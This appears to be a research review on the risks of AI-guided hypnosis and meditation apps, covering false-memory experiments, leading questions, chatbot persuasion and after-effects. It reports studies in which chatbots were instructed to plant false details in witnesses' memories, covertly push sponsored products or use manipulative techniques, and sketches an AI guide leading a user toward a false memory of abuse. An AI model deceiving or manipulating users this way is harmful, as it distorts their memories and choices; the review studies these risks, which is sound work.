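*Imagination inflation* (Garry, Manning and colleagues, 1996) tested whether imagining a childhood event makes people more confident that it happened. Participants rated how likely it was that each event on a list had happened to them. Two weeks later they imagined some of the events, then rated the whole list again. Of those who imagined breaking a window with their hand as a child, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who didn't imagine it.

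The 12% is why the experiment needed a comparison. Someone who gives an unusually low rating tends to give a higher one the next time, because the first rating was partly due to chance. This is called regression to the mean. In 2001, Pezdek and Eddy argued that it explained the whole effect, and Garry's group rejected the argument.

Garry's group has the better case. Regression should raise the ratings of imagined and unimagined events equally if they start from the same level, so it can't explain a difference between them. But it does exaggerate the effect when a researcher reports only the imagined events. In the window example, imagination accounts for about 12 of the 24 percentage points.

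Becoming more confident that an event happened is also much weaker than remembering it, since a person might only have moved from "definitely not" to "probably not". Implantation experiments test for false memories more directly. Researchers tell adults that an invented childhood event happened to them, often citing a relative, and then interview them about it. In the best-known version, the event was getting lost in a shopping mall. Chan and colleagues report that 25% of participants in the original experiment developed a false memory, and 35% in a larger replication.

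Scoboria and co-workers reanalysed eight memory-implantation experiments with 423 participants, using a single coding system. They found false memories in 30.4% of cases and some acceptance that the suggested event had happened in another 23%. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion contained personal information, the procedure involved imagination and no photograph showed the event. Because these features occurred together, the figure doesn't show how much imagination contributed.

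An AI guide that knows the listener's history and asks for vivid imagery could easily reproduce all three conditions. But it would not normally give the listener false assurance that the event took place, which is probably the most powerful part of an implantation experiment. The 46.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a typical session would create a false memory.

### Hypnosis and leading questions

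Many people believe that hypnosis recovers lost memories. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011) reports a representative telephone survey of Americans in which 55% thought hypnosis could enhance memory. Mazzoni and colleagues cite a 1994 survey of more than 850 psychotherapists in which 75% agreed that hypnosis lets people accurately remember things they otherwise couldn't.

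Some early experiments seemed to support this belief, but most did not control for the fact that people recall more on a second attempt even without hypnosis. When researchers first let participants recall until they could add nothing more, hypnosis produced little or no gain. Mazzoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Dywan and Bowers in which hypnosis doubled the number of accurate new items but tripled the number of errors.

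In *Hypnotic Hypermnesia* (1988), Whitehouse, Dinges and colleagues made participants answer every question about a film, even if they had to guess. Under this rule, hypnosis did not increase correct recall, but it raised people's confidence in answers they had earlier guessed. This suggests that some "recovered" memories are guesses that the person would otherwise have kept to themselves.

Hypnotists can also suggest a complete event. Laurence and Perry guided highly hypnotisable people to relive a night from the previous week and suggested that a loud noise had woken them. According to Mazzoni and colleagues, 63% accepted the suggestion, and 76% of those (about 48% of everyone tested) later remembered the noise as real. They all still believed the memory a week later, even after hearing a recording of the session.

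This result combines the effect of hypnosis with the effect of a false suggestion. In *Immediate and persisting effects of misleading questions and hypnosis on memory reports*, Scoboria, Kirsch and colleagues (2002) separated the two. They had 111 students listen to a story, then asked them neutral or misleading questions, either in or out of hypnosis. Finally, they asked everyone neutral questions without hypnosis to see whether the errors persisted.

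Students made more errors under hypnosis, and misleading questions increased errors more than hypnosis did. Hypnosis added about as many errors with neutral questions as with misleading ones, so it didn't make students especially vulnerable to being misled. The results also didn't depend significantly on how suggestible the students were, which fits the near-zero correlation between response to hypnosis and acceptance of leading questions.

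A second experiment, reported by Scoboria, Mazzoni and Kirsch in *Effects of misleading questions and hypnotic memory suggestion on memory reports*, cast doubt on the hypnosis effect. Among the 194 students tested, misleading questions again made answers less accurate and "don't know" answers rarer, but hypnosis did not harm memory reports.

The third experiment in the series suggests that the usual way of scoring answers can hide errors. Scoboria, Mazzoni and Kirsch (2008), in *"Don't know" responding to answerable and unanswerable questions*, asked people what they meant when they said they didn't know. A third of these answers meant that the video hadn't shown the thing in question, which is a mistake if the video had shown it. Counting these mistakes lowered accuracy scores, and did so more for hypnotised people than for others.

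In this experiment, people who were more hypnotisable also rated their answers more confidently in hypnosis than out of it, according to Mazzoni and colleagues. HealthDay's *Look Into My Eyes … Confidently* describes less direct evidence from an experiment in which hypnotised and non-hypnotised students said they were equally confident. When they were then given a chance to change their answers, the hypnotised students changed 16.9% of them, compared with 24.6% for the others.

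Leading questions are a better-established cause of false answers than hypnosis, which has an uncertain effect on accuracy and a somewhat clearer effect on confidence. Removing the hypnotic induction from an AI-led session would therefore leave most of the problem if the guide still asked leading questions.

People's expectations of hypnosis also seem to matter. Mazzoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wagstaff and co-workers told hypnotised participants that they would be able to tell correct items from incorrect ones. These participants did not show the usual errors and inflated confidence. Simply warning people that hypnosis can create false memories has been less effective. In one experiment, such warnings reduced errors during hypnosis but not afterwards.

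### Why courts restrict testimony after hypnosis

In the late twentieth century, police forces began to hypnotise witnesses and victims in the hope of finding new evidence, and courts had to decide whether these people could testify about what they remembered. A witness who has become sure of a false memory isn't lying, so cross-examination may not expose the error. Mazzoni and colleagues explain that courts excluded such testimony partly because they presumed that jurors would find a confident witness compelling.

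In Simons and Chabris's survey, 37% of respondents agreed that the testimony of one confident eyewitness should be enough to convict a defendant. Memory experts are much more wary of confidence. *Evaluating witness testimony* cites a 2006 survey in which 95% of 64 experts agreed that things other than accuracy can affect a witness's confidence. Jurors who believe that hypnosis improves memory may even trust a witness more for having been hypnotized, although the hypnosis made the testimony unreliable.

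Some courts automatically exclude memories that emerged under hypnosis, and others assess each case. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not automatically bar criminal defendants from testifying just because they had undergone hypnosis.

Scoboria and colleagues' first two experiments make it harder to justify automatically excluding witnesses who have been hypnotized, because misleading questions did more harm than hypnosis and courts do not exclude every witness who has answered one. But a lawyer can point out a leading question to the jury, while nobody can remove the extra confidence that hypnosis gives a witness. Exclusion is therefore easier to defend on the grounds that hypnosis inflates confidence than on the grounds that it reduces accuracy.

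Someone who uses an AI-led session to revisit an assault or an accident before speaking to the police could face the same challenge. It isn't clear whether a court would consider a product sold as meditation to be hypnosis. If the company kept logs, they could help show what the guide suggested.

### Mindfulness and false memory

Meditation guides rarely ask about past events, but Wilson and colleagues thought mindfulness itself might make memory less reliable. Mindfulness involves observing thoughts without judging or working on them. If it reduces the mental work that normally helps people recognize a thought as their own, they should find it harder to tell things they only thought about from things they saw.

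A person who reads "garbage", "waste", "refuse" and "landfill" often remembers seeing "trash", although it wasn't on the list. One experiment used this effect to test whether mindfulness meditation makes people more prone to false memories. In it, 153 students listened to a 15-minute recording that either guided them to focus on their breath or told them to think about whatever came to mind. They then saw one list of related words. When asked to recall it, 39% of the mindfulness group and 20% of the mind-wandering group included the missing word. The two groups recalled about the same number of real words.

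In the second experiment, 140 students studied six lists before the recording and six after it. False recall rose after mindfulness, to 34%, compared with 26% after mind-wandering. In the third, 215 students studied and identified words before and after the mindfulness recording. They wrongly recognised 20% of new words before it and 25% after it. But this experiment had no comparison group, so the extra errors might have come from tiredness or from confusion with the hundred words the students had already studied.

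Another problem, which Sherman and Grange identified in *Exploring the impact of mindfulness on false-memory susceptibility*, is that neither of the first two experiments included people who heard no recording. Mind-wandering might therefore have lowered false recall, instead of mindfulness raising it. The before-and-after comparison doesn't settle this, because the lists used beforehand were more strongly associated with their missing words and should have produced more errors.

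Sherman and Grange ran a larger replication with 287 participants and registered their plan in advance. They added a third group, who joined dots on paper for 15 minutes, and tested everyone on twelve lists.

| Experiment | Mindfulness | Mind-wandering | Joining dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, first | 39% | 20% | Not tested |
| Wilson and colleagues, second | 34% | 26% | Not tested |
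| Sherman and Grange | 37% | 37% | 33% |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. The data were 9.5 times more probable if the three conditions had the same effect on false recall than if their effects differed. The mind-wandering recording raised participants' mindfulness scores nearly as much as the mindfulness recording did, so it makes a poor control.

Other replications have had mixed results. *Mindfulness Meditation May Not Increase False-Memory* (Baranski and Was, 2017) found no difference in false recall between conditions. *Using a False Memory Paradigm to Understand the Cognitive Effects of Meditation* (Wendt, Bell and colleagues, 2021) found no effect on immediate recall, but a day later the meditation group recognised fewer words, both real and false. *The influence of focused attention and open monitoring mindfulness* (2023), however, reported results consistent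 with the original finding for two styles of meditation.

*Impacts of Mindfulness Meditation on Episodic Memory* (Metres and Nyhus, 2025), a review of 26 papers, concludes that mindfulness may either increase or reduce false memories. The timing of the meditation might explain some of the conflicting results. In two of the reviewed experiments, people meditated after studying words or just before being tested on them, and made fewer false identifications.

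The most careful replication found no effect, so a short breathing exercise probably has little influence on this kind of error. Word lists are also a poor model of a suggestive session. Nobody tells the participants that "trash" was on the list, so the experiments measure mistakes that people make unprompted, whereas a meditation guide who describes a childhood scene could suggest the false memory.

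### Chatbots that question witnesses

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can mislead people about what they saw. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of a shop robbery lasting two and a half minutes. After the participants played a short computer game, the researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group answered no questions at this stage. Another completed a written survey with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One of these mentioned the place where the robbers had left their car, although they had arrived on foot.

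The third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and the fourth answered them from a chatbot that ran on the language model GPT-4 and also commented on their replies. The researchers told both groups that they were talking to a police AI.

Researchers instructed a GPT-4 chatbot to confirm false details about a robbery and often to elaborate on them. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. No robber had one, but the participant later reported seeing it.

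The table gives the average number of false memories out of five. Chan and colleagues counted an answer as a false memory if the participant rated the false detail above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

| Group | Straight away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Written survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 1.82 | 1.84 |

People questioned by the GPT-4 chatbot at first formed 3.4 times as many false memories as people who were not questioned. After a week the ratio was 1.8, because the unquestioned group had developed more false memories. The scripted chatbot and the written survey did not differ significantly in how many false memories they produced, so the GPT-4 chatbot's comments, rather than just talking to a machine, made the difference.

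Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the GPT-4 chatbot as with no questioning (1.02 compared with 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). Some of this difference probably reflects how many people had any false memories, rather than how confident they were. Every answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 must include zeros from people who had none.

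These were ordinary typed conversations, without hypnotic induction, relaxation or imagery. The researchers had also told the chatbot to mislead people, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a chatbot does so by accident. A model that merely tends to agree with its users would repeat their mistakes, but it wouldn't normally invent police records to contradict them.

In a 2025 experiment by Pataranutaporn and co-workers, 180 people read an article and then, in some conditions, either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A chatbot that slipped false details into the discussion produced more false memories than a misleading summary did. The chatbot was again designed to deceive, and the conversation involved no induction. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that chatbots and users reinforced each other's false beliefs in real conversations, but it studied beliefs, not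 memories of events.

An experiment on AI-led sessions could combine Chan and colleagues' design with Scoboria and colleagues'. Participants would watch a video, have either a relaxing induction or a neutral conversation with an AI guide, and then answer neutral or misleading questions. If the results from human-led sessions carry over, the misleading questions will have the largest effect on errors, and the induction will add few.

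### A search for the root cause of a fear

Hypnosis apps could easily offer sessions that look for the origin of a problem. Suppose a woman tells an AI guide that she is afraid of lifts and wants to find the cause. The guide first asks what happened the last time she felt afraid. This is neutral because she has a recent experience to describe and the guide hasn't assumed anything about it. The guide then asks whether she remembers the fear beginning, and she says no. This question is neutral too, as long as the guide accepts that answer.

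The guide now tells her that part of her mind knows where the fear started, and invites her to go back to that moment. The prompt becomes leading here because it presupposes that a single event caused the fear and that she has stored a memory of it, neither of which has been established. It also makes "I don't remember" sound as if she is doing the exercise wrong.

She pictures a small, dark space, perhaps because she has been talking about lifts. The guide asks who closed the door, which adds another person and a deliberate act. When she names someone, the guide tells her she is doing well and that the memory is coming back, though until then she might have regarded the scene as something she imagined. If the system saves a summary that says a relative once shut her in a cupboard, the next session will begin with that as established fact.

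The guide could mislead her without intending to. She assumed in her request that a root cause exists, and a model that tries to be helpful might accept that assumption. A reviewer who searched the transcript might find no false statements by the guide about her past, because it only asked questions and encouraged her answers.

Human hypnotists have long used a similar procedure, called age regression, in which people "go back" to an earlier time. The review *Remembering what did not happen* notes that it is hard to tell whether what they recall is accurate or invented. One clue is that people often report implausibly early memories. Mazzoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which Malinoski, Lynn and Sivec asked 80 adults for their earliest memory. Of those who were hypnotised, 23% reported one from before age two, compared with 3% of the others. After a second interview, 35% of the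 hypnotised group reported a memory from before 18 months.

Mistakes are most serious when the scene involves abuse. Mazzoni and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian clinicians, who reported that 17.5% of women who began therapy without memories of abuse "recovered" such memories during it. Therapists who used many recovery techniques reported more of these cases. That doesn't prove the techniques created the memories, since therapists who expect to find hidden abuse may use more techniques and interpret more of what they hear as abuse. Some of the memories may also have been true. But a therapist can look for other evidence before treating such a memory as fact, whereas an app would leave a frightened user to decide alone whether to accuse someone.

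## Influence on choices and conduct

False memories can lead people to act on things that never happened, but an AI guide could also try to influence conduct directly, for example by encouraging a listener to buy something, vote for someone or stop seeing a friend. Researchers have long asked whether hypnosis can make people act against their interests or values, but their experiments used human hypnotists. The best measurements of AI persuasion come from typed conversations with fully alert people. We can only extrapolate from either kind of evidence to AI-led sessions.

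### The snake and the acid

Two early experiments seemed to show that hypnosis can make people do dangerous things. Rowland (1939) and Young (1952) reported that hypnotised people would reach for a dangerous snake and throw acid at an assistant. When Rowland asked 42 unhypnotised people to pick up the snake, all but one refused to go near it. In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) doubted that these comparisons were fair, because the hypnotists had pressed the hypnotised people much harder than the others. They repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with better controls.

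Each participant sat in front of a box with a window. After taking a coin, a piece of chalk and two harmless reptiles out of the box, the participant faced three tasks. The first was to pick up a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill, with bare hands. The second was to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid, after watching the acid eat into it for about a minute. The third was to throw the acid in an assistant's face. The researchers had silently lowered a sheet of glass in front of the snake, and they swapped the acid for a harmless coloured liquid before the throw. The acid around the coin was real, but participants rinsed their hands in soapy water straight away.

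Six of the students were excellent hypnotic subjects. Another six had shown no response to hypnosis in at least two sessions, and one experimenter told them to fool the other, the hypnotist, by pretending to be deeply hypnotised. The hypnotist didn't know who was pretending, so he treated both groups alike. He also tested two groups of ordinary, wide-awake students. He took it for granted that one group would comply, and hinted to the other that he expected them to refuse.

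| Group | Tried to pick up the snake | Tried to take the coin | Threw the "acid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotised | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Pretending to be hypnotised | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Awake, compliance expected | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Awake, refusal expected | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hypnotised group, asked again awake the next day | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The sixth hypnotised student became upset at the sight of a harmless lizard, so the researchers stopped. They also tested a group that skipped the harmless objects and animals, but treated its members inconsistently, so the results are hard to interpret. University staff who were informally shown the tasks all refused even to take the coin.

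Every student who was pretending to be hypnotised also complied, and so did most of the waking students when the hypnotist expected it. Young's comparison of hypnotised people with the same people awake had made hypnosis look powerful. In interviews afterwards, nearly all of those who had complied said they had felt safe because responsible scientists were running the experiment. Some assumed that the snake had no venom left or that the assistant would duck, and one thought the assistant was an illusion created with mirrors.

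The students' trust in the researchers, together with the hypnotist's evident expectations, was therefore enough to produce the behaviour. Hypnosis may still add something, but this comparison couldn't show it, because everyone who was pretending to be hypnotised complied and the figure could go no higher. Orne and Evans conclude only that the earlier experiments had not shown what people took them to show.

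The hypnotised students also experienced the tasks differently, which a count of who complied doesn't show. They said they had been more passive under hypnosis, and less concerned about the consequences or what safeguards existed. Someone who hasn't considered safety at all might be slower to notice that something looks wrong, and so to stop, than someone who complied after deciding the situation was safe.

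These results suggest that hypnotists have no special power, but trust can still put people at risk. The students' trust was justified only because the researchers had taken precautions, and the students would presumably have reached for the snake just as readily if nobody had lowered the glass. People who use a hypnosis app may likewise assume that a reputable company has had experts check what the guide tells them. If the company hasn't, or if it wants something from them, their trust will make them just as compliant.

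### Hypnotists who abused their position

Some hypnotists have exploited people's trust. Orne (1972), in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?*, discusses three who admitted doing so to their therapist, Milton Kline. One, a physician, said he had used hypnosis to seduce women. A student said he had used it to seduce young children. Another physician, furious that a patient kept eating between meals, suggested to her under hypnosis that she would kill her pet dog if she continued. She ate between meals again, killed the dog and had a psychotic episode.

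Orne also describes a criminal case, reported by Reiter in 1958, in which a man robbed a bank after a posthypnotic suggestion to do so. The court convicted the hypnotist as an accomplice and treated the robber as mentally deranged. The court noted the long and intense relationship between the two men but declined to rule on whether hypnosis had caused the crime.

These cases are good evidence that hypnotists have abused people, but not that hypnosis made the victims comply, because nobody can know what would have happened without it. Therapists who never use hypnosis have also exploited patients, and Orne argues that in each case the relationship was enough to explain what happened. Orne had earlier reviewed experiments and criminal cases in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis* (1962) and found the evidence contradictory and inconclusive. None of the legal cases he examined involved a hypnotist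 making a stranger do something destructive.

Orne's account also has weaknesses. He set aside alleged sexual assaults, the abuse people most fear from a hypnotist, because it is hard to establish whether hypnosis played a causal role. He also explains the victims' behaviour by guessing at their hidden wishes, with no more evidence than others offer for the power of hypnosis. In the case of the children, it was abuse whether or not hypnosis caused them to comply.

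He compares hypnosis to alcohol. A small drink can loosen people's behaviour far more than its chemical effect would explain, because "I am drunk" gives them an excuse. Hypnosis may similarly embolden a hypnotist to ask for something and give the other person a reason to go along. Software doesn't need boldness, but a listener could still feel that being hypnotised permits things they would normally refuse.

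Anyone who runs an app should also worry about how much the relationship matters. A guide that someone confides in and then listens to every night for a year is closer to the cases Orne describes than a single session with an unfamiliar voice.

### How long posthypnotic suggestions last

A posthypnotic suggestion is the most obvious way for a session to influence what people do later. In one experiment, researchers suggested to hypnotised people that they would touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". A receptionist in the waiting room then said the word as people left and again when they came back the next day. Five of the 17 hypnotised people responded on both days, and none of those pretending to be hypnotised did.

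Here, unlike in the snake experiment, hypnotised people behaved differently from pretenders, and did so when the hypnotist was absent. But the suggested act was trivial, and most of these excellent subjects still didn't respond consistently, much as in the repeated tests of the suggestion to blurt out a word.

Asking people openly can work better than giving them a posthypnotic suggestion. In Cosmic Pancakes' *Amanda Barnier Interview*, the psychologist describes giving highly hypnotisable people 150 postcards and a posthypnotic suggestion to post one to her every day. *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting* reports that people who were simply asked to post the cards sent more of them than people given the suggestion. A company that wants users to open its app each morning would probably get better results from a reminder than from a posthypnotic suggestion.

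The effects of suggestions about feelings can last for at least a week. *Increasing handgrip strength via post-hypnotic suggestions with lasting effects* tested a cue meant to make people feel strong. Ratings of strength among the 24 people in the hypnosis group rose by 16.1 points straight after the session. A week later, using the cue raised them by 7.5 points. In *Post-hypnotic safety suggestion improves stress coping with long-lasting effects*, Schmidt, Rohleder and Engert (2024) taught 60 people a cue for feeling safe and also reported long-term effects from a single session.

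A change in feeling doesn't necessarily change what people do. In an experiment described in *Feeling Safe With Hypnosis*, participants under hypnosis wrote the letter S on a sheet of paper and were told that it now stored a feeling of safety. They later played a gambling game with this sheet and with a neutral one. Their brains responded almost identically to large and small rewards with the first sheet but not with the neutral one, yet they took the same risks with both.

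The closest evidence on shopping is less reassuring. *The nature and persistence of the effects of posthypnotic suggestions* tested a suggestion that made healthy food more desirable. Participants rated 170 pictures of food and then filled an online basket for an imaginary week of quarantine, once with the suggestion active and once with it switched off. With it active, they liked and chose more healthy food and less unhealthy food. They weren't spending money, and the suggestion encouraged a preference many people would welcome. The study also doesn't show whether simply asking them to shop healthily would have worked as well. Still, it shows that a session can affect which products people pick afterwards, and a company could use suggestions to promote a brand instead of healthy food.

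People seem to ignore some suggestions that conflict with what they want. Orne retells a story that Pierre Janet published in 1889 about a hypnotised woman at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris. In front of an audience of judges, she willingly "stabbed" people with rubber daggers and "poisoned" them with sugar. When the students who stayed behind suggested that she was alone and would undress, she woke at once. She had apparently known all along which acts were pretend.

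Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people can deliberately resist hypnotic suggestions. Young asked participants to choose a suggestion before hypnosis and then resist it, and they succeeded. When Wells repeated the experiment, participants couldn't resist. Orne thinks the hypnotists' expectations probably explain the difference. If he is right, telling people before a session that they can refuse any suggestion may help them do so.

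### How well chatbots persuade

Unlike experiments on hypnosis, experiments on AI persuasion test whether a chatbot can change people's opinions or choices, usually by giving them reasons. They are also far larger and more recent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no persuasive conversation. Combining the most effective methods would have moved them by an estimated 15.9 points.

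Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on people's moral values, or on drawing out their experiences sympathetically, did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information added only 0.4 of a point. Extra training mattered more, and two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

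More recent models can persuade people better than skilled humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with crowd workers, elite debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 conversations. Debaters who had prepared for hours, with cash prizes at stake, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for the fundraisers.

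The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

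Findings about political arguments may not apply to shopping, where people often have no firm opinion to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately people identified the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

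| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a chatbot, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

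In an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when a chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used search results. The warning and labels together made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who preferred their book to a dollar in cash fell by only about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. The stakes were low and many of the books were probably good enough, so the experiment shows that chatbots can steer people between acceptable options, but not that they can sell people things they don't want.

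In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly. They had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India make decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read one-sided information cards. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency, and gave the other version the same goal without that instruction.

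In the policy conversations, the first version used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Yet the two were often about equally successful, so counting manipulative phrases in a transcript is an unreliable way to judge a system's influence. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear when someone was already resisting. The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where its safety training may have made its replies duller and the information cards were unusually persuasive.

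### A listener who isn't arguing back

All of these chatbot experiments used text, and the participants were awake, reading and able to reply. Several of the findings suggest that a chatbot would be less persuasive in a relaxation session. For example, in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation was 41% more persuasive than a short written message for one model and 52% more persuasive for another. A guide that talks while the listener lies silent is closer to the written message.

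A session also has less room for information than an ordinary conversation. The unconstrained AI in the 2026 experiments wrote about 1,900 words per 14-minute conversation, while a guide speaking at a slow 100 words a minute would say 1,400 in the same time. The need to keep the listener relaxed limits the guide more than the slower pace does, because reciting 37 facts about immigration or pension funds would disrupt that relaxation.

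However, a listener who isn't arguing back may not be objecting silently either. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may leave readers less opportunity to think of objections, and a session that encourages people to stop analysing might have the same effect without presenting any facts. Psychologists have generally found that opinions people adopt with little thought fade sooner. A relaxed listener might therefore accept more at the time but keep less of it, though the fading would matter little for a decision made on the spot.

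Personal information could also matter more in a session. The political chatbots knew people's opinions and demographic details, whereas a meditation app may know that someone is lonely or afraid of losing their job. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier studies of tailored messages conflict, and that one found messages were clearly more persuasive when they matched a person's psychological profile.

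The shopping experiment is probably a better model for a session than the political ones, because it depends more on trust in a recommendation than on winning an argument. But its participants had come to choose a book, and the conversation was about books. Nobody knows whether people would accept a recommendation as readily from a voice that was helping them fall asleep.

### A subscription offer inside a session

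Suppose a sleep app's free trial is about to end. Twelve minutes into a session, the guide starts linking the listener's calm to staying a member. When the session finishes, the screen offers a one-tap renewal. The company could have made the same offer the next morning, outside a session.

Promotion during a session is arguably a special kind of risk because listeners have agreed to try to be receptive and put off judging what they hear, and encouraging that attitude raises suggestibility. They would normally be wary of a sales pitch, but here they have been told that wariness gets in the way. If a suggestion to renew a subscription works, the wish to renew will seem to be their own. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, people failed to spot most of the promotion even though they were alert and reading. Someone listening with closed eyes can't see a "Sponsored" label or scroll back to check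 what the guide said.

Even if a session's influence fades within weeks, it is still valuable to a company that can repeat the session every night. Hackenburg and colleagues made some models more persuasive by generating at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and using software to choose the one most likely to change the person's mind. An app could similarly choose the wording most likely to make users renew their subscriptions, and end up with manipulative sessions that no employee had designed.

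There is also a strong case that this is ordinary persuasion in a new setting. More than a century of research has not convincingly shown that hypnosis makes people do things they find unacceptable. An induction increases the response to suggestions only modestly, and in one study people sent more postcards when openly asked to than when given a posthypnotic suggestion. The methods that make chatbots most persuasive depend on supplying information, which suits a sales chat much better than a bedtime session. Shops have long played pleasant music, and advertisers have long tried to attach good feelings to products. On this view, regulators who concentrate on hypnosis would neglect the ordinary chatbot, which can already persuade most people to pick a sponsored book.

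The sceptical case is more convincing for serious decisions. Nothing in the evidence suggests that a soothing voice could persuade a contented person to empty their savings account, unless they already trusted it enough to do so without a session. The case is weaker for small decisions that people don't care much about. The food experiment suggests that a session can shift such choices, and a company needs only a modest shift. If the offer inside the session raised renewals from 5% to 6%, a million trial users would take out 10,000 extra subscriptions.

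The offer can be manipulative even if it doesn't work. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm of a bad outcome from the harm of bypassing someone's reasoning, which occurs even if the attempt fails. The listener agreed to suggestions about sleep, not about spending money. A sales message during the session takes advantage of their agreement not to scrutinise what they hear, even if a banner the next morning would have sold just as many subscriptions.

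No published study appears to have tested the same commercial offer or political message with and without a session, so how much a session adds to the influence of either is still unknown. A company with a sleep app could make the comparison using its own renewal figures, but its users have no way to learn the result.

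## Distress, dissociation and delusion

A session can harm a listener even if nobody is trying to influence them. Some people panic as they relax, some relive painful memories, and some come away feeling detached from themselves. No published trial appears to have counted such harms systematically in AI-led sessions. The evidence on hypnosis comes from human guides and recordings, and that on delusions from ordinary chatbot conversations. Meditation research is the closest match, because some recent trials tested recordings that people played alone from an app.

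### After-effects of hypnosis

Clinical trials of hypnosis report very few adverse events. *The Rate of Adverse Events Related to Hypnosis During Clinical Trials* (Bollinger, 2018), which used data from a public register of trials, reports no serious events that were likely to be due to hypnosis and a rate of 0.47% for other events, or two of the 429 participants. Finding no serious events in a group of that size is compatible with a true rate of serious events of up to about 0.7%.

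Several trials in the register gave no data on adverse events, and the others reported them in very different ways. All the trials used hypnosis for problems related to medical conditions or procedures, not for psychiatric conditions, whereas an app that offers help with anxiety will attract anxious people. *Meta-analytic evidence on the efficacy of hypnosis*, which covers 49 meta-analyses, mentions one patient who felt slightly dizzy and another who left a trial after having a panic attack during a session. Eight of the 49 stated that none of their trials had reported adverse events, but the researchers may not have asked participants about them.

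Researchers find more after-effects when they ask about them. In one study, interviewers questioned 107 college students who had taken two suggestibility tests. Minor after-effects were reported by 5% of students after the Harvard scale and 29% after the Stanford scale, Form C, which concentrates more on perception and thinking. With one exception, confusion and distorted thinking occurred only after the Stanford test. Adding exercise and conversation at the end of the session made no significant difference. These results indicate that the content of a guide's suggestions may matter more than how carefully the session ends.

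Orne (1965), in *Undesirable effects of hypnosis*, reported minor after-effects in 2 to 3% of several thousand students in his laboratory. These were mild headaches, drowsiness, nausea or dizziness, and no student had the anxiety attacks or breakdowns that therapists described. In one group of 20, five students reported headaches and dizziness. The five had come in the same car, where one of them told the others about a friend who couldn't come out of a trance. Their symptoms went away once they had talked about it. Expectancy can evidently cause unwanted symptoms as well as the responses a hypnotist suggests.

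Therapists reported more problems. Orne cites a survey of 301 practitioners who used hypnosis. Just over 27% had seen at least one unexpected and probably alarming reaction, most often anxiety, panic or depression. Five cases of psychosis occurred directly after hypnosis. The 27% is a share of practitioners, not patients, so a practitioner who had seen one bad reaction counted the same as one who had seen fifty.

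Orne thought that the students were safe because they expected to leave as they had arrived, whereas patients came to be changed, which can be frightening. He describes two patients who had been deeply hypnotised in experiments but couldn't enter hypnosis in therapy until he promised not to treat them that day. Dentists, who used hypnosis only to relieve pain, rarely saw bad reactions. *Hypnosis for Symptom Management in Adult Cancer Patients* also reports that unexpected reactions are more common in psychotherapy than in the treatment of physical symptoms. It cites psychologists who had to interrupt relaxation therapy in 3.8% of their patients because of adverse effects.

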